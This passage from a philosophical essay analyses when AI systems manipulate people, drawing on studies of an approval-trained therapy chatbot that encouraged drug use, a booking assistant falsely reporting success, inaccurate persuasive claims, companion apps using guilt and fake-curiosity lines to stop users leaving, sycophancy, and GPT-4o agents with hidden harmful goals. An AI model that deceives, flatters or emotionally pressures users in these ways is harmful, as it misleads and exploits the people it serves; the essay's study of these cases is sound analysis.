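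In another setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use. When they rewarded encouragement to give in, the chatbot learned to provide it. The researchers then made only some users "gameable", meaning that they might approve of harmful replies, and described them in the background text as gullible or overdependent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them to give in while giving everyone else suitable advice.

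These are simulations, and Williams and colleagues admit that some of the set-ups are unrealistic. The results do not measure how often commercial chatbots behave like this, but they show that a reward for approval can be enough to produce the behaviour, even in a small model that initially behaved well.

The influencer-relative standard is easier to apply to the booking assistant. The chatbot receives the error message as input and then asserts the opposite. If we are willing to say that a chatbot believes anything, we can say that this one asserts what it does not believe, which is how Noggle defines lying.

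The therapist chatbot is a harder case. Williams and colleagues gave trained models a hidden scratchpad in which to reason before answering. Some of the reasoning looked like a strategy for manipulating the user, but more often the models produced distorted justifications for whatever the training had rewarded, which the researchers call "motivated reasoning". If we take the scratchpad as the best evidence of the chatbot's opinions, a chatbot that writes that drugs will help the user relax is sincerely trying to move him towards what it considers his ideal state. Like Werner's Egon, it would not be a manipulator, because the training that made it harmful would also have led it to believe it was helping.

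It is not clear that either chatbot meets a demanding definition of intent. Ashton, whose work Carroll and colleagues discuss, requires that a system could have acted otherwise, can observe the result, foresees its action causing that result, and benefits from it. The booking assistant could have admitted the error. But after training it may receive no ratings, and it might mislead the user from something more like habit than foresight.

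Manipulation may not require foresight. Some butterflies have spots on their wings that look like the eyes of a larger animal and frighten birds. Neither the butterfly nor evolution intends this. But the spots, unlike a misprint, are there because they frighten birds that have nothing to fear. The booking assistant's false report is there for a similar reason. Training kept it because users who believed it gave a thumbs-up, and after a failed booking, that belief was false.

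Trickery theorists could drop intent as a condition and still exclude accidents by requiring that a behaviour persist because of the faulty mental states it causes. Either a person's plan or a training process could explain why it persists. This requirement also fits Noggle's later Mistake Account.

### False claims that nobody aimed at

In experiments on political persuasion, people reasoned about what a chatbot told them and ended up with some false beliefs, although nobody was trying to deceive them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments testing how well 19 language models could persuade 76,977 adults in Britain of positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement before and after a conversation.

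The researchers gave the models different instructions, such as to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral values, or just to be as persuasive as possible. The most effective instruction, to present plenty of high-quality facts and evidence, moved people by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be persuasive. Conversations with more checkable claims were generally more persuasive.

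They were often less accurate too. An automated check, which agreed well with human fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of the claims across all the experiments as accurate. But telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence reduced the share of accurate claims to 62 per cent, from 78 per cent under the other instructions.

The falsehoods do not seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. This is weak evidence by itself, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But they also found that conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims. They cautiously conclude that inaccuracy was a by-product.

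A second set of experiments supports this. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared chatbots with several groups of human persuaders. One group was 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The chatbots still moved people's opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The chatbots' advantage seems to come from how much they said. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and their messages were more than five times as long as the debaters'. Chatbots limited to the debaters' message length and speed made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants'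 feeling that the other party had lied or made things up.

Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Suppose one participant, Ruth, changes her mind about a housing policy because a chatbot gave her 37 claims, nine of them false. If manipulation must bypass reasoning in the strict sense, the chatbot has not manipulated her, because she thought about what she read. The hidden-influence account gives much the same result, because she can see the arguments. Participants in the 2026 experiments were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, so withholding this information probably contributed little to the persuasion.

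On the influencer-relative standard, there is also no manipulation, unless the chatbot in some sense takes the nine claims to be false. Ruth would be like someone who forms false beliefs by trusting an honest but unreliable newspaper. A purely objective standard would count her case as manipulation, because her beliefs are faulty and the chatbot caused them. But by that standard the newspaper also manipulates its reader, and few people would call an honest mistake manipulation.

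The test of what keeps a behaviour going better separates the booking assistant from Ruth's chatbot. Without falsehoods, the booking assistant would have no way to please the user after a failed booking. Ruth's conversation would probably be just as persuasive if nine true claims replaced the false ones. The chatbot misinformed her, but that isn't how it persuades. It might still rely on another mistake. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of how strong a case is. If Ruth was impressed by the quantity, she gave it more weight than it deserved, and the chatbot would be exploiting a fault of judgement even if all 37 claims were true. The experiments don't establish whether this is how it worked. Each claim may have added a little more support, or more claims may have made it more likely that one of them would appeal to her.

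In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, it compared at least 12 possible replies and picked the one with the highest score. The score did not take into account whether the reply revealed reasons. For the open-source models, this method made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Under the indifference account, Klenk's first condition implies that this is manipulation, and many people would agree. It also implies that the method would be manipulative even if every reply the model picked were true and relevant, which is harder to accept.

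Baron's concept of recklessness may be the most useful one for judging the people involved. A campaign manager who deployed such a chatbot before anyone had measured its accuracy might only have been naive. One who had read these results and deployed it without checking its claims would be reckless, even if he hoped most of them were true.

### Objective and effect in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has to cover the same cases while people still disagree about machine minds. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The prohibition applies only if the system does this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision causes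 someone significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The word "effect" means that nobody has to have aimed at the distortion, but "purposefully" seems to require intention. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which discussed the wording before the Act was final, suggests a way to reconcile the two. It treats intent as planning towards an objective, so a technique can be purposeful if it belongs to a systematic pattern and did not arise by chance. On that reading, the chatbot therapist that encourages gullible users to take drugs could fall under the prohibition even though its makers only wanted good ratings. The booking assistant uses a deceptive technique just as systematically, but a missed flight is probably not a significant harm. Ruth's case is doubtful because the false claims may not be a technique at all and it is hard to say what harm her new opinion does.

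The Article draws on bypass theories in referring to subliminal techniques and on trickery theories in referring to deceptive ones. Its requirement about informed decisions is closer to trickery, because someone with false beliefs is badly informed however well she reasons. The requirement also resembles an objective standard, since it concerns what happens to people's decisions and not what anyone thinks would be ideal for them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* warns against tying manipulation too closely to covertness, which it treats as a good proxy that sometimes backfires.

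However, the wording fits faulty beliefs better than faulty emotions. If a chatbot makes someone feel far too guilty or frightened, she may still know every relevant fact. A court would then have to decide whether her feelings had impaired her ability to make an informed decision or had only led her to make a bad one.

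## When is an emotional appeal by an AI system manipulative?

A court deciding whether a chatbot had made someone feel too guilty would need some idea of how guilty she ought to have felt. Noggle's 1996 ideals for emotion suggest three questions to ask about a feeling that an AI system produces in someone:

- Truth: are the beliefs behind the feeling true?
- Strength: is the feeling about as strong as the situation warrants?
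- Attention: does the feeling direct her attention to what matters for her choice?

An objective standard suits these questions because a chatbot may have no opinions about how its users should feel. An appeal is manipulative only if the chatbot also makes it because such feelings get results, just as the booking assistant made false reports because they got results.

### Four appeals

Suppose Dana tells her companion app, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend or partner, that she is going to bed. It replies that it exists only for her and needs her to stay. She feels guilty because she believes that leaving will hurt it. That belief is probably false even if chatbots can have feelings, because an ordinary chatbot produces text when a message arrives and does nothing between messages, so it would not feel lonely while she is away.

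Even if the belief were true, guilt would be the wrong feeling. Guilt fits wrongdoing, and Dana does nothing wrong by going to sleep. If a company had built something that suffered whenever a customer went to bed, she might pity it, but only the company would have reason to feel guilty. The guilt also makes her wonder whether she is a bad friend when she should be thinking about how tired she is.

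A different chatbot answers the same goodbye with "I'll miss you. Sleep well!" People disagree about whether a chatbot can miss anyone, and so about whether the message is true. But Dana may not read it as a report of a feeling, just as she doesn't read "Dear Madam" at the start of a letter as an expression of affection. In that case, the message doesn't give her a false belief. A moment's warmth is not excessive, and she is leaving anyway, so it doesn't distort a choice. The case would be different if she believed the chatbot and began to cut short evenings with friends for its sake.

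Now suppose she tells an AI assistant that one side of her face is drooping and her words are coming out wrong. It replies in capital letters that she may be having a stroke and must call an ambulance. This frightens her. Her fear is apt because the danger is real and urgent, and it focuses her on calling for help. The assistant could still go wrong in a small way by adding "I'm terrified for you", which would give her a false belief about the assistant if it feels nothing. "These symptoms are alarming" would work as well and be true.

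Finally, an AI system working for a charity sends Dana an accurate description of a real family who have lost their home in a flood. Her sadness rests on true beliefs and draws her attention to the family's suffering, which is a reason to give. Whether her sadness is too strong depends partly on how much she already cares, as with the descriptions of starving children in Rwanda. A system that wrote to each reader separately could learn which readers were anxious and send them the most harrowing version because they gave the most, which would be manipulation even if every word were true.

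Bypass accounts classify the four appeals differently. On the strict reading of "bypassing reason", none is manipulation, since Dana can think about every message. The hidden-influence account gives much the same result, because Dana can see all four appeals. Its defender could say that the companion app hides its purpose, which is to keep her using a product. But "I'll miss you" may have the same purpose, so the account would have to treat the two alike.

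The broadest bypass account counts all four cases as manipulation, even the stroke warning, unless it borrows a standard for when a feeling is appropriate, as it had to for the cigarette packets.

| Appeal | Truth | Strength | Attention | Ideal-deviation account | Strict bypass | Hidden influence | Widest bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt for leaving | Probably fails | Fails | Fails | Manipulative | Not manipulative | Only if a hidden purpose counts | Manipulative |
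| "I'll miss you" | Disputed | Passes if mild | Passes | Depends on what she believes and does | Not manipulative | Only if a hidden purpose counts | Manipulative |
| Alarm at stroke symptoms | Passes | Passes | Passes | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Manipulative |
| Real suffering | Passes | Depends on the reader | Passes | Not manipulative unless it exploits excess | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Manipulative |

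### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

The guilt appeal comes from real companion apps. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what these apps do when a user tries to leave. They first checked how often people say goodbye to a chatbot, since a user can simply close the window. In three collections of real conversations, between 11.5 and 23.2 per cent contained a farewell, and people who had exchanged more messages were more likely to say goodbye.

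They then tested six popular apps, sending 200 farewells to each. The abstract calls these 1,200 "real farewells", but the language model GPT-4o wrote the users' messages. After four exchanges of small talk, the researchers sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. Two of them sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics, and some replies used more than one:

- Premature exit (34 per cent of manipulative replies): the app suggests that the user is leaving too soon.
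- Emotional neglect (21 per cent): it implies that leaving will hurt it.
- Pressure to respond (20 per cent): it asks questions that seem to demand an answer.
- Fear of missing out (16 per cent): it hints at something the user will miss.
- Restraint (13 per cent): it writes as though the user could not leave without its permission.
- Ignoring the goodbye (3 per cent): it carries on as if nothing had happened.

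The share of manipulative replies ranged from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, with Character.ai, Replika and Talkie in between. The average for these five apps was 37.4 per cent. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none, and including it lowers the average to about 31 per cent. These figures cover replies to new users after a few minutes, so they don't measure what the apps write to someone who has used them for a year.

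To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then send it a farewell. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five lines based on the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
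| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.9 |
| Premature exit | 43 | 1.0 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.5 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.6 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.6 |

All five lines kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The abstract's increase of "up to 14×" refers to the number of messages, though, and the most effective line kept people only about 80 seconds longer. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, this line worked equally well after five-minute and fifteen-minute conversations.

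### Guilt, weakness or curiosity?

People stay an extra minute for many reasons, so staying does not prove manipulation. De Freitas and colleagues therefore asked participants how angry, curious, guilty and entertained they had felt when Jessie replied, and estimated which of these feelings accounted for the longer stays.

Guilt accounted for none of the effects, not even that of the most obvious guilt appeal, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The researchers had expected this, because people seldom feel very guilty about someone they met fifteen minutes ago. Guilt may matter more in longer relationships. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) reports on diaries and interviews with 16 young adults who had AI companions as romantic partners. Some of the companions claimed to need their users' care or begged for their love. A study of 16 people can't establish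 how common this is or how much guilt it caused, but these users had, in their own view, far more to feel guilty about than people who had just met Jessie.

On Noggle's 1996 definition, a guilt appeal can be a manipulative attempt even if it makes nobody feel guilty. But someone has to make the attempt, and De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether these appeals come from developers' instructions or emerge in training. If training keeps the appeals because users stay in the conversation to be polite, the guilt they seem designed to produce does not explain why training keeps them.

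Many participants stayed to be polite. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had replied to one of the five lines, and classified about 43 per cent of the participants as responding politely. Among those who received the guilt appeal, the figure was 54 per cent. One participant told the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too". It is hard to find a serious fault in this politeness, because a person can thank a chatbot from habit without believing that it has feelings to hurt, and good manners are worth practising.

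Others were annoyed. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that they sent a quick retort and left. When Jessie wrote that it had grabbed them by the arm, some replied "weirdo..." or asked whether it was threatening them. Irritation at such a message seems appropriate, although the company that wrote it might be a better target than the chatbot. The restraint message therefore kept people chatting for an average of 47 extra seconds, apparently without tricking many of them. On Noggle's account, it may be a bad way to treat customers without being manipulative, unless someone designed it to provoke more anger than it deserves.

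These 250 conversations don't show that participants were akratic, that is, that they kept chatting despite judging that they should stop. Three quarters of them repeated that they were leaving, which can look like akrasia, but typing "I'm leaving now" is part of leaving, as it is when someone says goodbye twice on a doorstep. Showing akrasia would have required asking participants whether they thought at the time that they should already have closed the chat.

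A better candidate comes from IBTimes UK's *AI Breakups Are Leaving People Totally Shattered*. A Danish man in his fifties, called Martin in the article, tried to end a relationship with an AI character called Quinn, which answered with pleas such as "Keep me anyway". When he questioned whether staying was healthy, Quinn dismissed health with an expletive. This reply appealed to a desire that might be stronger than his judgement that he had reason to go, without disputing that judgement, much as Satan appealed to Christ's hunger. If Martin stayed for a while although he thought he should leave, the Mistake Account would count his staying as a mistake even if he had no false beliefs about Quinn.

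That leaves curiosity, which explains why the most effective line worked: "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." Every participant in the coded conversations who received it showed curiosity, often by asking what the thing was. Ideally, curiosity rests on a true belief that there is something to find out, and is no stronger than that thing warrants.

By that test the line was a trick, at least on some participants. Jessie gave the same reply to everyone in the group, whatever they had talked about, so it can't have been holding back a particular thought about any of them. A participant who stayed because she believed it was holding something back had a false belief, unlike one who guessed that the chatbot would make something up and stayed to see what. The questionnaire can't be used to distinguish these two cases, since it covered only whether participants had wanted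 to learn what the chatbot would say next.

A bypass theorist can explain this case equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Alan Strudler's suggestion that manipulation works through a chain of events that succeeds "only because the person is unaware of that chain". A participant who knew the line was a stock reply would probably have ignored it and left. Open guilt appeals are still harder for a bypass theorist to explain.

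Curiosity also drew the least resentment. In a last experiment, 1,137 people each read a single exchange, and they rated all five lines more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Those who read the guilt appeal were much more inclined to stop using the app than those who read the neutral goodbye (70 against 46 on a 100-point scale), but those who read the curiosity line were not (43). Companies therefore have the least reason to drop the curiosity line, which also kept people longest.

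De Freitas and colleagues treat the absence of enjoyment as evidence of manipulation, because if people had stayed for fun, the tactics might have given them something they valued. A trickery theorist should reject that test. Dana would not enjoy talking to the assistant about her stroke symptoms, but she would be right to stay. Users may have enjoyed talking to the therapy chatbot that encouraged them to take drugs, but their enjoyment would not rule out manipulation.

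### Flattery by agreeable models

Praise usually feels better than guilt, but a person can enjoy praise and still be misled by it. Flattery violates the ideal that beliefs should be true when it makes someone think she is cleverer, kinder or more in the right than she is. It can also give her more pride than she has earned.

Researchers call language models "sycophantic" when they agree with users or praise them too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments on people who received advice about a conflict with someone else. Participants advised by a sycophantic model were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict than those advised by a less agreeable one. They also rated the model's answers as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

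An exploratory analysis suggests how this might happen. The sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person or raise that person's point of view. Suppose Dana has walked out of her sister's birthday dinner after an argument, and asks a chatbot whether she overreacted. It tells her that she was protecting her boundaries and that her feelings are valid. Perhaps they are, but her sister had spent two days cooking, and the reply doesn't draw Dana's attention to that. The chatbot has violated the ideal of attention, even if everything it told her was true.

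Whether Dana's opinion of herself is now inaccurate depends on who was at fault. The experiment measured how much people changed, but to tell whether they moved away from the ideal, we would also need to know what the ideal was in each case. Some people are right to leave a conflict unrepaired, and a model that talked them out of apologizing to a bully would have made their view of themselves more accurate. The effect was averaged over many quarrels, so the model probably misled some people and rightly reassured others.

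The increase in trust is more damaging. A model that agrees with everybody gives Dana no evidence that she was right, because it would have agreed with her sister too. If she thinks an impartial adviser has taken her side, she is mistaken about its impartiality, even if she was right about the dinner. Lucinda is in a similar position, because her employee Carlos gave her deserved praise but would have praised her even if she hadn't earned it.

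The participants' preference for flattering answers also suggests why flattery persists, since developers train models partly on which answers users prefer. If participants preferred these answers because they mistook agreement for good judgement, then flattery survives training because of the mistake it causes, which is what separates manipulation from an accident. If they just liked being agreed with and knew that this was why they preferred the answers, the case is closer to choosing something they enjoy than to being manipulated.

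The hidden-influence account handles this case quite well. Dana can see the praise, but she can't easily see what a franker model would have added about her sister. The strict bypassing account handles it less well, because Dana may think carefully about the reply and may become more convinced the more she does.

### Anthropic's rules for Claude

In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a long statement of the values and behaviour it hopes they will have. *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the post announcing it, describes the document as a crucial part of training but adds that the models' outputs might not always match it. The document is therefore evidence of what Anthropic means by manipulation, not of how Claude behaves.

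Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes manipulation as an attempt to influence people "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency", which is the language of a bypass account. Yet a few lines earlier it allows Claude to change people's minds by appealing to emotions or self-interest "in ways that are accurate and relevant". This is close to a trickery account, since accuracy corresponds to the question about truth and relevance to the question about attention.

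The two passages are consistent if bypassing someone's rational agency just means influencing her in a way that isn't on the permitted list. The stroke warning is then legitimate, even though it works by fear, because the fear is accurate and relevant. The companion app's guilt appeal is illegitimate, even though Dana can see it and think about it, because the guilt is neither. Both judgments depend only on accuracy and relevance, so the word "bypass" adds nothing to the test.

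The passage on emotional appeals doesn't address how strong an appeal may be. A chatbot might tell a healthy traveller, accurately and relevantly, that people have died of blood clots after long flights, and describe one death so vividly that she cancels her holiday. Anthropic could stretch "accurate" to rule this out, because excessive fear misrepresents the danger. Or it could extend its rule that Claude should not convey beliefs with more or less confidence than it has, since fear, like confidence, can be excessive. But as written, that rule applies to beliefs, and someone who knows the exact odds can still be too frightened to fly.

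In one of Anthropic's examples, someone's pet has died of a preventable illness, and the owner asks whether he could have done something differently. Anthropic does not want Claude to say that nothing could have been done if that is untrue. Claude could instead point out that things look clearer in hindsight and that the owner's grief reflects how much he cared. If he blames himself far more than he should, this reply is non-rational counselling in Noggle's sense, because Claude chooses what to emphasize in order to bring his guilt down to a reasonable level. If an owner had ignored a suffering animal for weeks and felt only slightly bad about it, the same reply would reduce guilt that was already too weak.

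Anthropic also says that Claude should avoid flattering users or encouraging them to rely on it when that isn't in their interest. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because she is good for them and not because they feel compelled. This concern about compulsion goes beyond whether users' feelings are accurate. It is closer to Noggle's concern with akrasia, since a user might have no illusions about a chatbot and still be unable to stop opening it.

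### Is there a right way to feel about a chatbot?

All of this assumes that we can say when guilt, affection or grief is apt, which is hard between people and much harder with chatbots. Suppose one of Dana's friends thinks her companion app may have feelings, and another thinks it is a program that produces likely sentences. The first friend may find some of Dana's guilt reasonable, while the second will find it absurd. On Noggle's account, whether the app manipulated her depends on how guilty she should have felt, which is what the friends already disagree about.

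Asking the manufacturer doesn't settle whether a chatbot has feelings. Anthropic says it is uncertain whether Claude might have some kind of consciousness or moral status. Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal* reports that from 12 November 2026 the company's usage policy forbids prolonged and needless cruelty to its models. This precaution makes it harder to dismiss anyone who worries about a chatbot's feelings as confused, though it isn't evidence that the models have feelings.

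Agreement about the facts might not settle whether an emotion is faulty. Martin knew that a program was generating Quinn's messages, but said that another part of him felt that someone he loved was begging him to stay. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, recalls the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy whose digital creature died if neglected. Owners knew that it wasn't sentient but cared for it anyway. The sociologist Sherry Turkle said such objects push our "evolutionary buttons", a phrase that would suit a bypass theorist. But a child who fed a Tamagotchi did not necessarily have a faulty emotion, because caring for something in play does not require believing that it is alive.

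Grief is just as hard to assess. According to Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026), De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 posts from online forums about Replika and ChatGPT, written before and after major updates. When Replika removed erotic roleplay in 2023, the share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent, and some users wrote that their companion was "gone". These users had lost at least a source of comfort that they relied on. De Freitas says that attachment to an AI is "not problematic per se". So we can't call a feeling faulty merely because its object is a chatbot.

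An ideal-deviation theorist's best reply is that the account at least identifies what Dana's friends disagree about. They can ask whether the app has feelings, whether her leaving would hurt it, whether that would make leaving wrong, and whether it should matter when she is tired. Some of these questions are much easier than others. The friends need a theory of consciousness to answer the first, but they could ask an engineer what the app does between messages to help answer the second. They can agree that going to bed is not a wrong that calls for guilt, whatever they think about machine minds.

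The same applies to the worst incident in Hiniker's study, in which an AI companion threatened suicide after a user suggested ending the relationship. A companion app normally has no means of killing itself, and its company will go on running it for other customers. The user's fear would therefore rest on a false belief, whether or not such a system can suffer.

This reply doesn't cover everything. "I'll miss you" remains disputed because its truth depends on the question nobody can answer, and someone who has loved a chatbot for two years may take it more seriously than Dana does. No engineer can say how long a person should mourn a companion after an update. People who disagree about that will also disagree about whether a company that plays on the grief, for example by offering to restore the old personality for a fee, is manipulating its customers or selling them something they have good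 reason to want.

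## When does using a person's biases count as manipulation?

People often judge the same facts differently when someone presents them differently. Psychologists call regular errors of this kind "biases". Three ways of using them come up often in debates about manipulation:

- Framing: describing a fact as a gain or a loss, for example as a chance of survival or a chance of death.
- Setting a default: choosing which option takes effect if the person does nothing.
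- Anchoring: giving a first figure or suggestion that pulls the person's later judgements towards it.

An influencer can use a person's biases without saying anything false or stirring any strong feeling. That makes biases a hard test for trickery accounts, on which manipulation involves a faulty mental state. Sometimes the faulty state is easy to identify. In one of Sunstein's test cases, a beach hotel advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" and doesn't mention another $90 in compulsory fees. A guest who books at that price has a false belief about what she will pay. A more careful guest might read the small print and learn that a night costs $290, but still think of the place as a $200 hotel when she compares it with its neighbours. She believes nothing false about the price, but the first figure has too much influence on her judgement.

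### The surgeon and the cafeteria

In the two standard test cases, the influencer means well. A surgeon tells a patient that an operation has a 90 per cent survival rate, rather than that 10 per cent of patients die, because some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree when they hear the survival rate. A cafeteria manager puts the healthier food at eye level so that customers will choose it. Both are nudges of the kind that Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler recommend for getting people to make better choices.

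Some defenders of nudges argue that deliberate framing isn't manipulative because some framing is unavoidable. The surgeon has to give one figure or the other, or give one first, and something has to go at eye level. In reply, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a crowded subway train. He is bound to bump into people, but that doesn't excuse him if he deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. This is a good answer to the argument from unavoidability, but it doesn't show that the surgeon has done anything like what Jones did, since Jones harms his rival and the surgeon may be helping his patient.

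Klenk uses a school cafeteria as a counterexample to trickery accounts. He thinks the cafeteria's manager is arguably manipulating the pupils, even though the manager only wants them to eat healthier food and isn't trying to give them a faulty belief or desire. If the pupils end up choosing for a poor reason, that is at most a side effect. Klenk adds that a manager who did want pupils to choose for poor reasons would seem no more manipulative.

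A reply can draw on Noggle's 2018 paper on nudges. He writes that such nudges fail to draw attention to facts that are "true and relevant" to the decision (quoted in Klenk). The height of a shelf is no reason to eat what is on it, so something irrelevant still draws the pupils' attention, even if the manager means well.

Klenk's objection is weaker than it looks, because a manipulator need not want a fault for its own sake. Paul, for example, did not want Peter's anger for its own sake when he tried to make him angry. A better defence of the manager is that he probably thinks pupils pay too little attention to salad. If so, he is moving them towards what he considers ideal.

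The reply about attention also needs care, because it doesn't distinguish what attracts someone's attention from what she then attends to. A teacher who claps to get a class to look at a sum uses a noise that has nothing to do with arithmetic, but the sum deserves the pupils' attention. Similarly, salad is a real option at lunch, so a pupil who notices it is noticing something relevant. Her attention falls short of the ideal only if she looks at the salad so much that she misses something she had as much reason to consider, such as the soup on the bottom shelf. But a manager who put crisps at eye level for profit, while thinking pupils already noticed crisps too much, would be manipulating them by the same method.

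Defaults are harder for trickery accounts. In another of Sunstein's cases, a city requires utilities to supply clean energy to everyone who doesn't opt out, and customers can save money by opting out. Suppose a customer never opens the letter about it and so has no belief about her tariff, true or false. She is neglecting a relevant fact, but she would have neglected it just as much if the cheap tariff had been the default. The city's choice of default makes her inattention cost her money, but it doesn't make her less attentive. Noggle's manipulator tries to make people fall further short of the ideal than they already do, so the city's policy looks more like maneuvering than manipulation.

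By contrast, a customer who reads the letter, decides to switch and never gets round to it is acting against her own judgement, so the Mistake Account could count the default as manipulation if the city chose it because people put things off. A customer who takes the default as expert advice that clean energy is best for her own budget has a false belief. Because the same default can work on three customers in three ways, a trickery theorist has to know how it works on each customer before judging her case.

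### One sentence and two patients

Suppose that the true risk of dying in the surgeon's operation is 10 per cent, and that two patients, Alice and Beth, have both read in a leaflet that 10 per cent of patients die. Both could repeat the figure correctly, but a person's felt risk, meaning how large the risk feels to her, can differ from the number she would give. Alice feels the risk as if it were 20 per cent, while Beth feels it as if it were 10. The surgeon then tells each of them that 90 per cent of patients survive.

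| | True risk | Felt risk before | Felt risk after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10% | 20% | 12% | 10 points | 2 points |
| Beth | 10% | 10% | 5% | 0 points | 5 points |

Bypass accounts imply the same verdict on both conversations. The surgeon doesn't bypass either woman's reasoning in the strict sense, because both think about the odds. Both are manipulated on the hidden-influence account if neither can easily notice how the wording affects her. Both are also manipulated on the widest account, because the wording is a non-rational influence on each.

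On an objective ideal-deviation account, the surgeon has manipulated only Beth, because he has brought Alice's fear closer to what the danger warrants and taken Beth's further from it. This difference remains even if he explains that he quotes the survival rate because the death rate frightens people more than it should. He would then be hiding nothing, so on the hidden-influence account he would have manipulated neither patient. But Beth may still feel the risk as 5 per cent, just as people go on seeing an optical illusion after someone has explained it.

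Whether Beth's error affects her decision depends on how much risk is worth accepting. If the operation is worth having whenever the risk is below 15 per cent, Alice would have wrongly refused it and now rightly accepts, while Beth accepts either way. If it is worth having only when the risk is below 8 per cent, Beth goes from rightly refusing to wrongly accepting, while Alice refuses both times. Under the objective standard, manipulation depends on Beth's state of mind, so the surgeon manipulates her in both cases, even though the second is the only one in which he leads her into surgery she should have refused.

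On the influencer-relative standard, whether the surgeon manipulates his patients depends on what he thinks of them. If he believes that everyone exaggerates the risk, he is trying to correct both women, so he is counselling both, including Beth, whom he misleads. If he believes that both judge the risk correctly but wants his fee, he is trying to mislead both, so he acts manipulatively even towards Alice, whom he helps. He can treat them differently only if he knows how each feels about the risk. This is a reasonable way to judge the surgeon's character, but it would be of little use to a hospital choosing the wording of its leaflets.

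### Nearer the truth by a bad route

Someone might object that Alice got closer to the truth without good grounds. The survival rate added nothing to the information she already had from the leaflet, so she had no reason to become less afraid. If a person's ideal state includes having good grounds for being in it, the surgeon has made Alice fall short of it too.

A case from Klenk strengthens the objection. Kelly wants Bart to vote for Joe Biden. Klenk stipulates that there is ample evidence for supporting Biden, but Bart's views about whom to trust keep him from taking it in, and all the information he can take in supports Donald Trump. So Kelly appeals to Bart's enthusiasm for donkeys, the symbol of Biden's party, and Bart comes to believe that Biden is the right candidate. Klenk is unsure whether this is manipulation, but thinks the trickery account must say it is, because Kelly himself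 holds that people should base their beliefs on reasons available to them.

Alice has good evidence for her belief that the risk is 10 per cent, while Bart has no good grounds for his belief. The surgeon's wording doesn't change Alice's belief. It changes how much weight she gives the figure, and the leaflet's wording had led her to give it too much. So a trickery theorist can require good grounds for beliefs, and say that Kelly manipulates Bart, while accepting that the surgeon only counsels Alice. Noggle always meant non-rational counselling to include influence that works on feelings without giving new reasons.

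Part of the objection still holds. The surgeon could have shown Alice a drawing of a hundred people with ten of them shaded, which might have helped her see for herself how large the risk was. If he had the drawing in his desk and chose the framing because it got more patients to sign, Alice would have grounds for complaint. Reasons-tracking accounts explain her complaint more directly, since she may do the right thing for the wrong reason.

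### Agents with a hidden goal

The surgeon usually can't tell Alice from Beth, but an AI system that has talked to both for months might be able to. Suppose that 70 of every 100 patients are like Alice and 30 are like Beth. A chatbot that quotes the survival rate to everyone lowers the average error from 7 points to 2.9, though it misleads the 30 patients like Beth. If it used that wording only for patients like Alice, the average would fall to 1.4. But a chatbot rewarded for every operation booked would use the wording on anyone who might otherwise refuse, including patients who should refuse.

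Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested what happens when an adviser has a goal of this kind. They randomly assigned 233 people to talk to one of three agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first had instructions to serve the user's interests. The second had a hidden goal of steering the user to a particular harmful option. Under its instructions, it earned 100 points for success, 50 for getting the user to prefer another harmful option, and none if the user preferred the best one. The third had the same goal and a list of manipulative tactics from the psychological literature. All three had information about the user's personality.

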